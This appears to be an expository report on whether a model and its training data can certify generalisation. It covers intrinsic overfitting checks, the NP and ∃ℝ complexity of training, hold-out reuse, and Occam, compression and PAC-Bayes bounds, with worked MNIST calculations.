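# Can a trained model certify that it generalises? Intrinsic checks, supervised learning and NP

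## What generalisation is, and what a certificate is

In supervised learning, a computer works out a rule, called a model, from examples that come with the right answers, such as photographs labelled with the object they show or medical records that include the outcome of the treatment. These examples are the training data. A model is useful only if it also gives right answers on cases outside the training data, which is called generalisation. People normally check whether a model generalises by trying it on fresh examples. In *Circuit-Based Intrinsic Methods to Detect Overfitting*, Chatterjee and Mishchenko (2020) asked whether the model and its training data could be enough to tell. They suggested that a model which passed a suitable test would be a certificate of its own generalisation, and that a fast test of this kind would put supervised learning in NP, a class of problems from the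 theory of computation.

### Training error and true error

Take MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Its training set holds 60,000 small grey images, each with a label from 0 to 9. A model $h$ takes an image $x$ and returns a label. Its training error on a sample $S$ is the share of the examples in $S$ that it gets wrong:

$$L_S(h) = \frac{|\{(x,y)\in S : h(x)\neq y\}|}{|S|}$$

Its true error is the probability that it gets a new example wrong:

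$$L_D(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x)\neq y]$$

Here $D$ is the distribution that produced the training data. Nobody knows $D$, so nobody can compute the true error. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the definition also assumes the training examples and the new ones are independent draws from the same $D$.

A model generalises if its true error is close to its training error, and it overfits if its true error is much higher. A useless model can generalise. For example, a model that answers "0" to every digit image is wrong about nine times in ten on both the training set and new images, so there is almost no gap between its two errors. People want a model with both a low training error and a small gap.

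The extreme case of overfitting is a lookup table. Chatterjee and Mishchenko sketch one for MNIST that compares the incoming image with each stored training image, returns the stored label if there is an exact match, and otherwise returns "0". Its training error is zero, but its true error is about 90 per cent, because a new handwritten digit will almost never match a stored one pixel for pixel. Anyone can build such a table for any training set in which identical inputs always have the same label, so zero training error alone is no evidence that a model has learned anything.

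### What random labels did to the classical answer

Statistical learning theory dealt with the lookup table by limiting the family of models from which the learner may choose. A family's capacity is a measure of how flexible it is. One such measure, the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of examples for which the family contains a model to match every possible assignment of yes-or-no labels. If the capacity is small compared with the number of training examples, then with high probability over the sample the training error is close to the true error for every model in the family at once, so it does not matter how the learner picked its model. A family that includes lookup tables for the whole training set has no such guarantee.

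Neural networks already fit this account poorly. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 retrospective, points out that if the VC bounds were roughly tight, no network with even 100,000 parameters should do anything useful outside its training set. Yet networks with tens of millions of parameters were winning image-recognition contests. One could still hope that ordinary training reached only a small, simple subset of the functions a network can express.

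In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues reported an experiment that ended most of that hope. They replaced the training labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones, so the labels no longer had any relation to the images. Then they trained standard networks on it without changing the settings. One of these, a version of the Inception network with about 1.6 million parameters, reached 100 per cent training accuracy on both the true and the random labels. Its test accuracy was 85.75 per cent after training on the true labels and 9.78 per cent, about chance, after training on the random ones. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, with over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network still fitted 95.2 per cent of the random labels.

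The two Inception networks have the same training error, the same architecture and the same number of parameters, and the same procedure trained them both. One generalises tolerably and the other not at all. No quantity that is equal for the two can tell them apart, and that covers both training error and the capacity of the family. The connection with capacity is quite direct in the case of Rademacher complexity, another standard measure, defined for a family $H$ and inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ as

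$$\hat{R}_n(H) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\sup_{h\in H}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i h(x_i)\right]$$

Each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$, chosen by a coin flip, and for a yes-or-no task $h(x_i)$ takes the same two values. The formula measures how well the best model in the family can match these random labels. If the family can fit any random labelling, the value is about 1, the largest possible, so the bound on the true error is trivial.

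No theorem was refuted in 2016, but the classical guarantee no longer covers overparameterised networks, which have enough parameters to fit even random labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that a guarantee that holds for every distribution requires a small capacity. A family with a huge capacity may still do well on the distributions that actually occur.

### Hold-out sets and how they wear out

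Practitioners had never relied much on the bounds. They keep some labelled examples, the hold-out set, out of training and use the model's error on them to estimate its true error. For one fixed model and $n$ hold-out examples, the chance that the estimate is off by $\tau$ or more is at most $2e^{-2\tau^2 n}$. With 10,000 examples, the chance that it is off by two percentage points or more is below one in a thousand.

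With 200 examples, the same formula gives no guarantee at that precision. This is one drawback of the method, because the model cannot learn from the examples in the hold-out set. Someone with a few hundred patient records has to choose between training a better model and measuring its performance more precisely.

The other problem is reuse. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that the formula holds only if the model is independent of the hold-out set, but in practice people score many models on the same set. Suppose 1,000 models answer yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, and each is scored on the same 100 examples. The best will score around 66 per cent, although every one has a true error of one half. If the analyst fixed all 1,000 in advance, a correction for the number of tries deals with this. Usually, though,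 the analyst looks at the last score before deciding what to try next. The models then depend on the hold-out set through the scores, and the simple correction no longer applies. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) takes the strict view that a test set which has leaked information to the modeller can never be a true test set again.

Dwork and colleagues found a way to slow the loss of reliability that comes from reusing a hold-out set. The analyst queries the hold-out set only through their algorithm, Thresholdout. If a model's average results on the training and hold-out sets agree to within a slightly noisy threshold, the algorithm returns only the training figure. Otherwise, it returns the hold-out figure with noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. Since agreement reveals almost nothing about the hold-out set, the number of queries can be exponential in the set's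 size, as long as the analyst does not overfit too often.

The evidence suggests that hold-out sets wear out slowly in ordinary use. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet after years of competition on the old ones. Accuracy fell on the new sets, but later models kept their gains over earlier ones, which would have shrunk if they had come from fitting the test data. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks and chose training settings, such as the learning rate, using either a separate validation set or the test set itself. Tuning on the test set inflated the scores, but in 20 of the 24 pairings of architecture and benchmark in their main results, the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, and the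 ranking of models barely changed. On CIFAR-10 the two methods gave the same score in 48 per cent of runs, nearly always because they had picked the same settings. But each search tried only 30 settings, whereas what matters for a certificate is a search through millions of models for one that scores well.

A test set can also fail without being reused, if its examples get into the training data. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from public code repositories, was until recently a standard benchmark for frontier models. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that every frontier model tested could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement for certain tasks, so all of them had seen at least some of the problems in training. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that reports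 models' scores on the benchmark, now carries the label "Flawed". A replacement is hard to find. OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks in that set were broken.

### Finding an answer and checking it

Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. An algorithm that needs $2^n$ steps is not fast in this sense. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm can solve.

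For many problems nobody knows a fast way to find the answer, yet checking a proposed answer is easy. The standard example is satisfiability. Given a logical formula, is there a way to set its variables to true or false that makes the whole formula true? Take

$$(a \text{ or } b) \text{ and } (\text{not } a \text{ or } c) \text{ and } (\text{not } b \text{ or not } c)$$

Three variables allow eight settings, so one can try them all. With 300 variables there are about $2\times10^{90}$ settings, far too many to try. But if someone proposes $a$ true, $b$ false, $c$ true for the small formula, one pass through the brackets confirms that it works, because $a$ being true satisfies the first, $c$ being true the second, and $b$ being false the third. The same pass works for 300 variables, and the time it takes doesn't depend on how long the setting took to find.

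The proposed setting is a certificate, also called a witness, and the procedure that reads it and accepts or rejects is a verifier. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems that have a polynomial-time verifier that accepts some certificate of polynomial length whenever the right answer is yes, and rejects every certificate whenever it is no. An accepted certificate therefore shows that the answer is yes, whoever supplied it and however they found it. Finding a certificate that a given verifier accepts is an NP search problem, and it can be very hard. Every problem in P is also in NP. Whether every problem in NP is also in P is the P versus NP question, and most specialists have long expected the answer to be no.

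Fitting a training set is a problem in NP. The task is to decide whether some neural network of at most a given size, with weights of limited precision, has a training error of at most 1 per cent on the given examples. If one does, that network is the certificate, and the verifier runs it on every example and counts the mistakes. This verifier cannot check true error, because it would have to count mistakes on examples that it does not have.

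### Arthur, Merlin and the two claims

Chatterjee and Mishchenko wanted a verifier that did not need those examples. They call a method of detecting overfitting intrinsic if it relies only on the model and the training data, and extrinsic if it relies on anything more. A method that uses a hold-out set is extrinsic, and so is one that uses knowledge of how someone found the model, such as a registered count of the hypotheses they tried.

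More surprisingly, they also count capacity bounds as extrinsic, because a finished model does not show which space of models the search covered. The search may have covered much less than the model's family suggests, because the training procedure kept to a small part of it. It may also have covered much more, if someone tried many families and settings and delivered the best result, and a small network looks the same whether it was found on the first attempt or the ten-thousandth.

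They pose the problem as a story about two characters named after figures in complexity theory: Merlin, a powerful but untrustworthy prover, and Arthur, a verifier with limited computing power. Arthur wants a model built from a public dataset that grows slowly, such as quarterly company accounts with the stock returns that followed, or health data on treatments and outcomes. Merlin builds the model but doesn't disclose how, so it might be a lookup table. Arthur would normally test it on new data, but there will be none for months, and he cannot hold any back because Merlin has seen everything that is public. If Arthur can only run the model on the training examples, he cannot tell a lookup table from an excellent model, because both give the same answers there. The open question is whether he can do better by examining the signals that pass through the model as it computes.

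Chatterjee and Mishchenko proposed a first check of this kind, which disturbs rare signals in the model's circuit, and conceded that an adversary could evade it. Their two theoretical claims concern any intrinsic method that works. They suppose there is enough computing power to list every neural network up to a certain size. Many of these networks will fit the data well. A hold-out set can't identify the ones that generalise, because some networks will fit the hold-out examples too and fail everywhere else. An intrinsic method could identify them, and one could then regard a model that passes as "a certificate of generalization".

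Chatterjee and Mishchenko state the other claim in a single sentence, without deriving it. They write that if such a method also ran fast, the whole task of supervised learning would be in NP, whereas so far only fitting the training set is known to be in NP.

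## The argument that an efficient check puts learning in NP

Chatterjee and Mishchenko make two claims in the sentence where they mention NP. One, that fitting a training set is in NP, is standard. The other, about learning, cannot be true exactly as they wrote it, though a slightly different claim can be.

### Fitting a training set

Fitting is the problem of deciding whether some choice of weights makes a given network wrong on at most $k$ of the training examples. A choice of weights that does so is the certificate. Chatterjee and Mishchenko's MNIST network has 335,114 weights, so at 8 bits each the certificate is 2,680,912 bits long, about a third of a megabyte. Checking it on all 60,000 training images takes about 20 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

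A problem in NP is called NP-complete if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. In 1987 Stephen Judd proved that finding weights that fit a neural network to its examples is NP-complete, even if the network only has to be right on two thirds of them. His networks were large and irregular, which left open whether simple ones were easy to train. Blum and Rivest's *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988) proved that the problem is still NP-complete for a network with $n$ yes-or-no inputs, two hidden nodes and one output node. Each node multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and outputs $+1$ or $-1$ depending on whether the sum passes a threshold.

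Their proof translates a known NP-complete problem, set splitting, into training examples. The problem is to decide whether a set of items, some of which are listed together in groups, can be divided into two teams so that no group falls entirely within one team. With items 1, 2 and 3 and the groups {1,2} and {2,3}, putting item 2 on one team and items 1 and 3 on the other works. Each item becomes a negative example with a single 1 in its own position, here 100, 010 and 001. Each group becomes a positive example with a 1 for every member, here 110 and 011. The input 000 is also a positive example.

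Each hidden node divides the input space along a plane. Suppose the output node answers "positive" only for inputs that lie on the same side as 000 of both planes. Each item's example must then be separated from 000 by at least one plane, so the planes sort the items into two teams. If a single plane separated both 100 and 010 from 000, it would also separate their sum, 110, which is supposed to be positive. Group {1,2} therefore cannot lie within one team, and the same holds for every other group. This means that weights that fit the examples exist exactly when a valid division exists. Six more examples, in three extra dimensions, rule out the other ways the output node could combine the planes.

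This worst-case result means that any fast algorithm will fail on some training sets unless P equals NP. It is compatible with how easily Zhang and colleagues fitted random labels. Blum and Rivest also found that a different model can make the same data easy to fit. If the output node computes an exclusive-or and the inputs may take three values, fitting the three-node network is still NP-complete. But a single node that also receives the products of all pairs of inputs can fit every training set that this network can fit, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. A more flexible model can thus turn a hard fitting problem into an easy one, but a good fit is then weaker evidence about the true error.

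### How precise the weights may be

A certificate has to be short, but a weight that may be any real number can take infinitely many digits to write down. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) showed that fitting with real weights is complete for the class $\exists\mathbb{R}$, the existential theory of the reals. The standard problem in this class is to decide whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a real solution. The class contains NP. Most specialists believe, though nobody has proved, that it is strictly larger, in which case fitting with real weights is not in NP.

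Their proof turns equations into training examples. If the neurons only add up their inputs, a signal that passes through two weights $y$ and $z$ in a row is multiplied by $yz$, so an example with input 1 and required output 1 forces $yz=1$. Other examples force sums of weights to be zero. Together, these constraints can require, for instance, that $xy=1$ and $x=y+1$. The only solutions for $x$ are $(1\pm\sqrt5)/2$, neither of which can be written exactly with finitely many binary digits. Larger systems can have solutions that require irrational numbers of very high degree or an enormous number of digits to describe.

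How far this result extends depends on the network and the training error allowed. The 2021 proof used specially designed layouts with three output neurons. Bertschinger and colleagues extended it in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022) to ordinary two-layer networks with two inputs and two outputs. These use the ReLU, the most common activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. But the problem is in NP, even for real weights, when the network has a single output neuron and one hidden layer of ReLUs and no errors are allowed. For activation functions such as the sigmoid, which involves an exponential, *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) notes that there may be no algorithm that decides the problem.

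Abrahamsen and colleagues concede that their result presupposes exact arithmetic, whereas real networks run on 32-bit or even 8-bit numbers. It would be natural to conclude that rounding the weights settles the matter, but it doesn't quite. Doron-Arad (2025), in *On the Hardness of Training Deep Neural Networks Discretely*, studied networks whose weights come from a finite list. Fitting a two-layer network of this kind is in NP. Fitting a deep one may not be, even if every weight is 0, 1 or $-1$, provided that the neurons can multiply and divide. (The proof rests on two unproven assumptions, one of which is that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP.)

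The trouble there is that signals inside the network can grow too large to write down. A chain of 40 neurons that each square their input turns the number 2 into a number with over a trillion binary digits. So a verifier cannot always compute the network's exact output quickly, even when the weights are few and small. Chatterjee and Mishchenko's circuits avoid this problem by limiting signals to 16 bits and running sums to 24 bits, and a sum that would exceed the limit stays at the maximum. When weights and signals both have fixed precision, fitting is in NP, so the first half of their sentence is correct.

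### Why true error is different

According to Abrahamsen and colleagues, none of the papers on the complexity of training deal with overfitting. They call it a secondary problem that arises only once one can fit the data, but for a claim about learning it is the main problem. If we replace "wrong on at most $k$ training examples" with "true error at most $\varepsilon$", verification runs into a difficulty that no amount of computing power would remove.

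Suppose Merlin delivers a model $h$ that labels all 60,000 training images correctly. Under one possible distribution, $D_1$, $h$ labels every image correctly, so its true error is zero. Another distribution, $D_2$, has the same images, but its labels agree with $h$ only on the training images. Under $D_2$ the true error of $h$ is close to 1, as long as the training images are a negligible part of what the distribution can produce. The sample $S$ is equally probable under $D_1$ and $D_2$. Arthur has the same $S$ and $h$ in both cases, so any fixed check gives the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong in one of them.

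$S$ and $h$ therefore do not determine whether $h$ has a low true error, and an NP verifier receives no other input. Since it would have to reject every bad model on every sample, it would have to reject $h$ here and, by the same argument, every other model.

$D_2$ is rather contrived, since its labels were chosen based on a sample that had already been drawn. If someone had fixed both $h$ and $D_2$ beforehand, a random sample from $D_2$ would almost certainly have shown that $h$ was useless. So the argument rules out a check that is right on every sample, but not one that is right on most.

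In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) studied estimators, which take a model and its training data and estimate the model's true error. They proved that if the VC dimension of the family is at least twice the number of training examples, no estimator can be reliably accurate to much better than 12.5 percentage points for every learning algorithm and distribution. The failures affect at least 49 per cent of the combinations of algorithm and distribution considered in the theorem.

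This theorem is an obstacle to estimating the true error of an arbitrary overparameterised network, but it does not rule out a sound check. A check can reject good models and still be sound, whereas an estimator must be accurate for good and bad models alike. The theorem does suggest that a sound check will have to reject many models that generalise.

### A version of the claim that can be true

Chatterjee and Mishchenko define intrinsic methods in words and do not say exactly what an efficient one must guarantee. The definition and derivation below are this report's reconstruction.

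Fix the number of training examples $m$, a limit of $s$ bits on the size of a model, a tolerated true error $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. A check is a polynomial-time algorithm $A(S,h)$ that accepts or rejects, and its designer must settle on it before seeing $S$. It works for a distribution $D$ if, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over a sample $S$ of $m$ examples from $D$, both of these hold:

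$$\textbf{Soundness:}\quad \text{for every } h \text{ of at most } s \text{ bits, if } A(S,h) \text{ accepts, then } L_D(h)\le\varepsilon$$

$$\textbf{Completeness:}\quad \text{for some } h \text{ of at most } s \text{ bits, } A(S,h) \text{ accepts}$$

Either condition is trivial to meet alone, since a check that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Because nobody knows $D$, Arthur would like soundness to hold for every distribution. Completeness cannot hold for every distribution, if only because no model can predict labels that are pure noise.

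Given such a check, a learner can take the sample $S$, search for a model that $A$ accepts, and return the first one it finds. By completeness such a model exists, and by soundness every accepted model has a true error of at most $\varepsilon$. The search is an NP search problem because the candidates are at most $s$ bits long and $A$ checks each of them in polynomial time. This is PAC learning (learning that yields a model of low true error with high probability over the sample), and all the computational difficulty is in the search.

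NP consists of yes-or-no problems, so the search for an accepted model must be turned into yes-or-no questions. The question "Is there an accepted model for $S$ whose description begins with these bits?" is a decision problem in NP, with the rest of the description as the certificate. A learner that could get answers to such questions would first ask whether any accepted model begins with 0. If so, it would keep the 0, and if not, it would try 1. It would then move on to the second bit. The MNIST network's description is 2,680,912 bits long, so the learner would need at most a few million answers to spell out an accepted model in full. A fast algorithm for NP problems would therefore carry out the search.

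But the problem that is in NP concerns acceptance by $A$, not true error. A verifier for satisfiability directly checks the property we care about, so whenever it accepts a setting of the variables, the formula is true under that setting. Arthur's check confirms only that $h$ passes a test. A separate theorem links passing the test to low true error, but with an exception for a share $\delta$ of unlucky samples, on which a bad model may pass. Arthur cannot tell from $S$ whether his sample is one of these. "Supervised learning is in NP" is best read as shorthand for the claim that, with high probability over the sample, learning reduces to an NP search problem.

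A trivial check also satisfies the definition if a fast, deterministic learning algorithm for $D$ already exists. The check runs that algorithm on $S$ and accepts $h$ only if $h$ is the model it outputs. This check is sound and complete, but it is no use to Arthur, who would not need Merlin if he could run the algorithm himself. Every problem in P is in NP for the same reason, since the verifier can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. The reduction to NP is therefore interesting only where good models are hard to find. Arthur also needs more than completeness, because he wants his check to accept good models produced by methods he knows nothing about.

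### Ninety fresh examples, or thirty-six million

Chatterjee and Mishchenko say in a footnote that a hold-out set "would not help us here", meaning that fresh examples can't replace the check for someone who lists all networks up to a certain size. They don't explain why, but a short calculation shows what they have in mind.

Take $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$, and start with a single model that someone fixed before drawing the hold-out set. If its true error is above 5 per cent, it gets any one fresh example right with a probability below 0.95, and the chance that it gets $m$ of them right is below $0.95^m$. We want this to be at most 1 per cent:

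$$0.95^m\le 0.01 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m\ge\frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.95}\approx 89.8$$

So 90 examples are enough. Arthur can accept the model if it gets all of them right, and a bad model will pass this test at most once in a hundred times. This doesn't depend on the model's size or how it was trained.

Now suppose there are 1,000 models, each with a true error only just above 5 per cent. On average about ten of them will get all 90 examples right. To guard against this, one can use the union bound: the probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. With $N$ models, the chance that any bad one passes is at most $N\times0.95^m$. Networks with 335,114 eight-bit weights come in $2^{2{,}680{,}912}$ versions, which gives

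$$2^{2{,}680{,}912}\times0.95^m\le0.01 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m\ge\frac{2{,}680{,}912\,\ln2+\ln100}{-\ln0.95}\approx 36.2\text{ million}$$

That is about 600 times the size of the MNIST training set. Each additional bit in the model's description requires about 13.5 more examples, so each eight-bit weight requires about 108.

The union bound is pessimistic because it ignores overlap. Many of these networks compute the same function. For example, reordering the 256 neurons within each of the three hidden layers doesn't change any output. Allowing for this lowers the total by only about 68,000 examples, or 0.2 per cent. Other kinds of overlap might lower it far more, but showing this would require some knowledge of neural networks. Langford (2005) proved in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* that no significantly better bound follows from the number of classifiers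 alone. He constructed a learning problem in which the bound is nearly exact, because every classifier reads a separate feature of the input and their mistakes are therefore independent given the right answer.

The simplest argument therefore requires 36 million, though fewer may be enough. A hold-out set of ordinary size wouldn't help either way, because searching the whole list for networks that fit the hold-out images turns those images into more training data. Seldin (2025) makes this point in a lecture-notes heading, which says that whether something is a test set depends on how you use it rather than what you call it.

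The gap between 90 and 36 million comes from whether the classifier is chosen before or after the examples are drawn. Langford describes each bound as an exchange between a Learner and a Verifier, much like Merlin and Arthur. In the hold-out method, the Learner commits to a classifier before the Verifier draws the examples. The Learner can be arbitrarily powerful and dishonest, because it cannot tailor the classifier to examples it has not seen. For a bound based on training data, the Verifier draws the examples first and the Learner then picks a classifier to suit them, so something else must be fixed before the draw. In Langford's version, this is a set of weights over all the classifiers the Learner might pick.

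In Chatterjee and Mishchenko's story all the data are public, so Merlin has seen every example before he commits to anything. The only thing that Arthur can fix in advance is the check. It is not enough, then, for the check to be reliable for each model taken separately:

$$\text{for every } h:\quad \Pr_S\big[A(S,h)\text{ accepts and }L_D(h)>\varepsilon\big]\le\delta$$

Consider the check that accepts any model with no mistakes on 90 training examples. It satisfies this condition, by the calculation above. Yet Merlin can beat it every time with a lookup table of those 90 examples. Each particular table was very unlikely to match the sample, but Merlin writes his table after he has seen which sample came up. What Arthur needs is a uniform guarantee, with the choice of model inside the probability:

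$$\Pr_S\big[\text{there is an } h \text{ such that } A(S,h)\text{ accepts and }L_D(h)>\varepsilon\big]\le\delta$$

Researchers dispute whether guarantees of this general type can cover the networks people actually train. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives examples of overparameterised models for which even the tightest uniform bound, restricted to models that the training procedure picks, fails to explain why they generalise. Soundness is a weaker requirement in one respect, because it applies only to models that the check accepts. Arthur can make the guarantee easier to obtain by accepting fewer models, most simply by accepting only those with a short description.

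## Certifying a model by its length

Suppose Arthur accepts a model only if it gets every training example right and its description is at most $b$ bits long. This check is intrinsic, and a short counting argument proves it sound. The argument goes back to *Occam's razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth, 1987), which showed that any fast method of finding a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with the observations is a PAC learning algorithm.

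### Counting the short models

Before he sees the data, Arthur fixes a code, which is a rule for turning strings of bits into models. The code could be a programming language, or a network layout whose weights the bits spell out. Since there are $2^k$ strings of exactly $k$ bits, the number of models with a description of at most $b$ bits is no more than

$$1+2+4+\dots+2^b=2^{b+1}-1$$

Take one of these models and suppose its true error is above $\varepsilon$. As in the calculation for hold-out examples, it gets all $m$ examples right with a probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. By the union bound, the probability that any bad model of this length fits the whole sample is below $2^{b+1}e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Arthur wants this to be at most $\delta$, which limits $b$:

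$$2^{b+1}e^{-\varepsilon m}\le\delta\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad b\le\frac{\varepsilon m-\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln 2}-1$$

For MNIST, with $m=60{,}000$, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$, the limit is

$$b\le\frac{3000-4.6}{0.693}-1\approx4{,}320\text{ bits}$$

The length limit is 540 bytes, or a program of about 617 characters at seven bits each. With probability at least 99 per cent over the sample, every model within that limit that fits all 60,000 images has a true error of at most 5 per cent.

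The MNIST network takes about 2.68 million bits, some 620 times the limit. A lookup table for random labels is also too long. Storing 60,000 labels with ten possible values takes about 199,000 bits, 46 times the limit, and the table also needs some way to recognise the images. A cleverer code would almost certainly not help Merlin with random labels, because there are about $2^{199{,}316}$ ways to label the images and fewer than $2^{4{,}321}$ short models. The chance that any short model fits a random labelling is therefore below $2^{-194{,}995}$, so a network like the one that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels has almost no chance of passing.

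Arthur can accept longer models if he accepts a weaker guarantee. To guarantee only that the true error is at most 50 per cent, he can accept models of up to 59,992 bits, about one bit per example (using $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ itself rather than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$). At 90 per cent, the error rate of pure guessing, the limit is 199,308 bits. The guarantee therefore becomes worthless at almost exactly the length a model needs to store the labels.

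The proof assumes only that the examples are independent draws from $D$. Merlin may find his model in any way, even by trying all $2^{4{,}321}$ candidates, because the union bound covers them all. So the guarantee is uniform, and the check is sound for every distribution. The check is also complete for any distribution whose labels follow a rule that can be written in $b$ bits, because that rule fits every sample.

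The check must also be fast, but a program may run forever. Arthur can give each program a time limit and reject it if it has not produced an answer by then, as Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) do in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*.

In practice, the most important condition is that the programming language must be fixed before the data is drawn. If Merlin could design the language after seeing the sample, he could include a one-word command that looks up the MNIST labels, and a program consisting of that word would pass. The language can be as large as Arthur likes, even Python with all its libraries, provided that none of them contains the training set.

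### What a length limit rejects

A model can be excellent and still be too long to certify by its length. Singhal and colleagues asked a language model to propose programs to explain a set of labelled examples, ran each program, and kept the one with the lowest error on held-out examples. With 200 labelled examples, the method often recovered the exact rule. In one search for a rule that identifies prime numbers, the first proposals were guesses about digits and the last was the Miller–Rabin test, a standard primality test, which matched all the labels.

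Length alone could not have certified such a program. For programs of $L$ characters from an alphabet $\Sigma$ that fit all $m$ examples, Singhal and colleagues give the bound

$$L_D(h)\le\frac{L\ln|\Sigma|+\ln(2L^2/\delta)}{m}$$

With 128 possible characters, a program of only 100 characters needs about 10,000 examples to guarantee an error rate of at most 5 per cent. With 200 examples, the bound on the error rate is about 2.5, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Researchers call such a bound vacuous. The evidence for the recovered programs came from the held-out examples, so it is extrinsic.

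Noisy labels cause a different problem. If one MNIST label in a hundred were a random mistake, there would be about $2^{6{,}740}$ ways to choose the 600 wrong labels and what each was changed to. A model that fits all the training data must reproduce these mistakes, which would usually take about 6,700 bits, more than the whole allowance. Arthur would also reject the perfect rule, because it disagrees with those 600 labels.

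He can fix this by allowing training errors. Suppose the code is prefix-free, meaning that no description is the beginning of another, and write $|h|$ for the length of the description of $h$ in bits. In any such code the numbers $2^{-|h|}$ add up to at most 1, so Arthur can divide the failure probability $\delta$ among the models and give each one the share $2^{-|h|}\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it then holds for all models at once that

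$$L_D(h)\le L_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{|h|\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Arthur no longer has to choose a maximum length in advance, since longer models get weaker guarantees. But because of the square root in this formula, a small gap requires a very short model. For a gap of five percentage points on MNIST, the model must be no longer than 426 bits. A sharper version takes account of how low the training error is. It allows about 2,130 bits if the model gets 1 per cent of the training examples wrong and Arthur wants a true error of at most 5 per cent.

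The derivation above does not prove Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely to be true, because it uses only the fact that there are few short descriptions. Arthur could pick $2^{4{,}320}$ enormously complicated programs, number them, and use the numbers as descriptions, and the guarantee would be just as strong. Simple models have an advantage only if the data come from a source that simple models can predict. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, a paper in the philosophy of science, notes that the original papers and a standard textbook could easily give the impression that such results prove the razor. The notebook entry *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) objects to that reading altogether.

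### Describing a model by its examples

Merlin can also save bits by pointing to training examples that Arthur already has. Sample compression, which Littlestone and Warmuth introduced in 1986, applies to models that can be rebuilt from a few of these examples. A support vector machine, for instance, separates two classes with a boundary that depends only on the examples nearest to it. If Merlin names those examples, Arthur can run the same algorithm on them and get the same boundary.

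To prove this sound, suppose Merlin names $k$ of the $m$ examples and Arthur rebuilds the model with a procedure fixed beforehand. For any particular choice of $k$ examples, the other $m-k$ had no influence on the model, so they work like a hold-out set. A model with a true error above $\varepsilon$ gets them all right with a probability of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{m-k}$. Merlin chose the $k$ examples after seeing the data, so Arthur must add up the probabilities for every choice Merlin could have made:

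$$\binom{m}{k}(1-\varepsilon)^{m-k}\le\delta$$

With the MNIST figures, $k$ can be a little over 500. The pixels of 500 images take about 3.1 million bits, but specifying which 500 of the 60,000 images to use takes only about 4,170 bits. The limit is nearly the same as before, but it covers a different set of models. A large neural network qualifies, however many bits its weights take, if someone trains it on 500 images with a fully reproducible procedure and it then labels the other 59,500 correctly. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) gives a version of the bound that tolerates mistakes on the remaining examples, and reports that the Pick-To-Learn algorithm has produced tight bounds for deep networks in this way.

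This takes Arthur computing time, since he has to repeat the training on the named examples. The method also gives him no useful guarantee if the network needed most of the data to become accurate.

### Distance from a prior

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the code with a probability distribution $P$ over models, called the prior, which Arthur fixes before seeing the data. Merlin then delivers a second distribution $Q$ instead of a single model. To label an image, Arthur draws a model at random from $Q$ and uses its answer. The cost depends on how far $Q$ is from $P$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

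$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\right]$$

A standard form of the theorem, which Bazinet and colleagues attribute to McAllester with a later improvement by Maurer, holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every $Q$ at once:

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[L_D(h)]\le\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[L_S(h)]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)}{2m}}$$

If $Q$ puts all its probability on one model and the prior gives that model probability $2^{-|h|}$, the divergence is $|h|\ln2$. The length bound contains the same term, so it is a special case of the divergence bound, up to a small logarithmic term.

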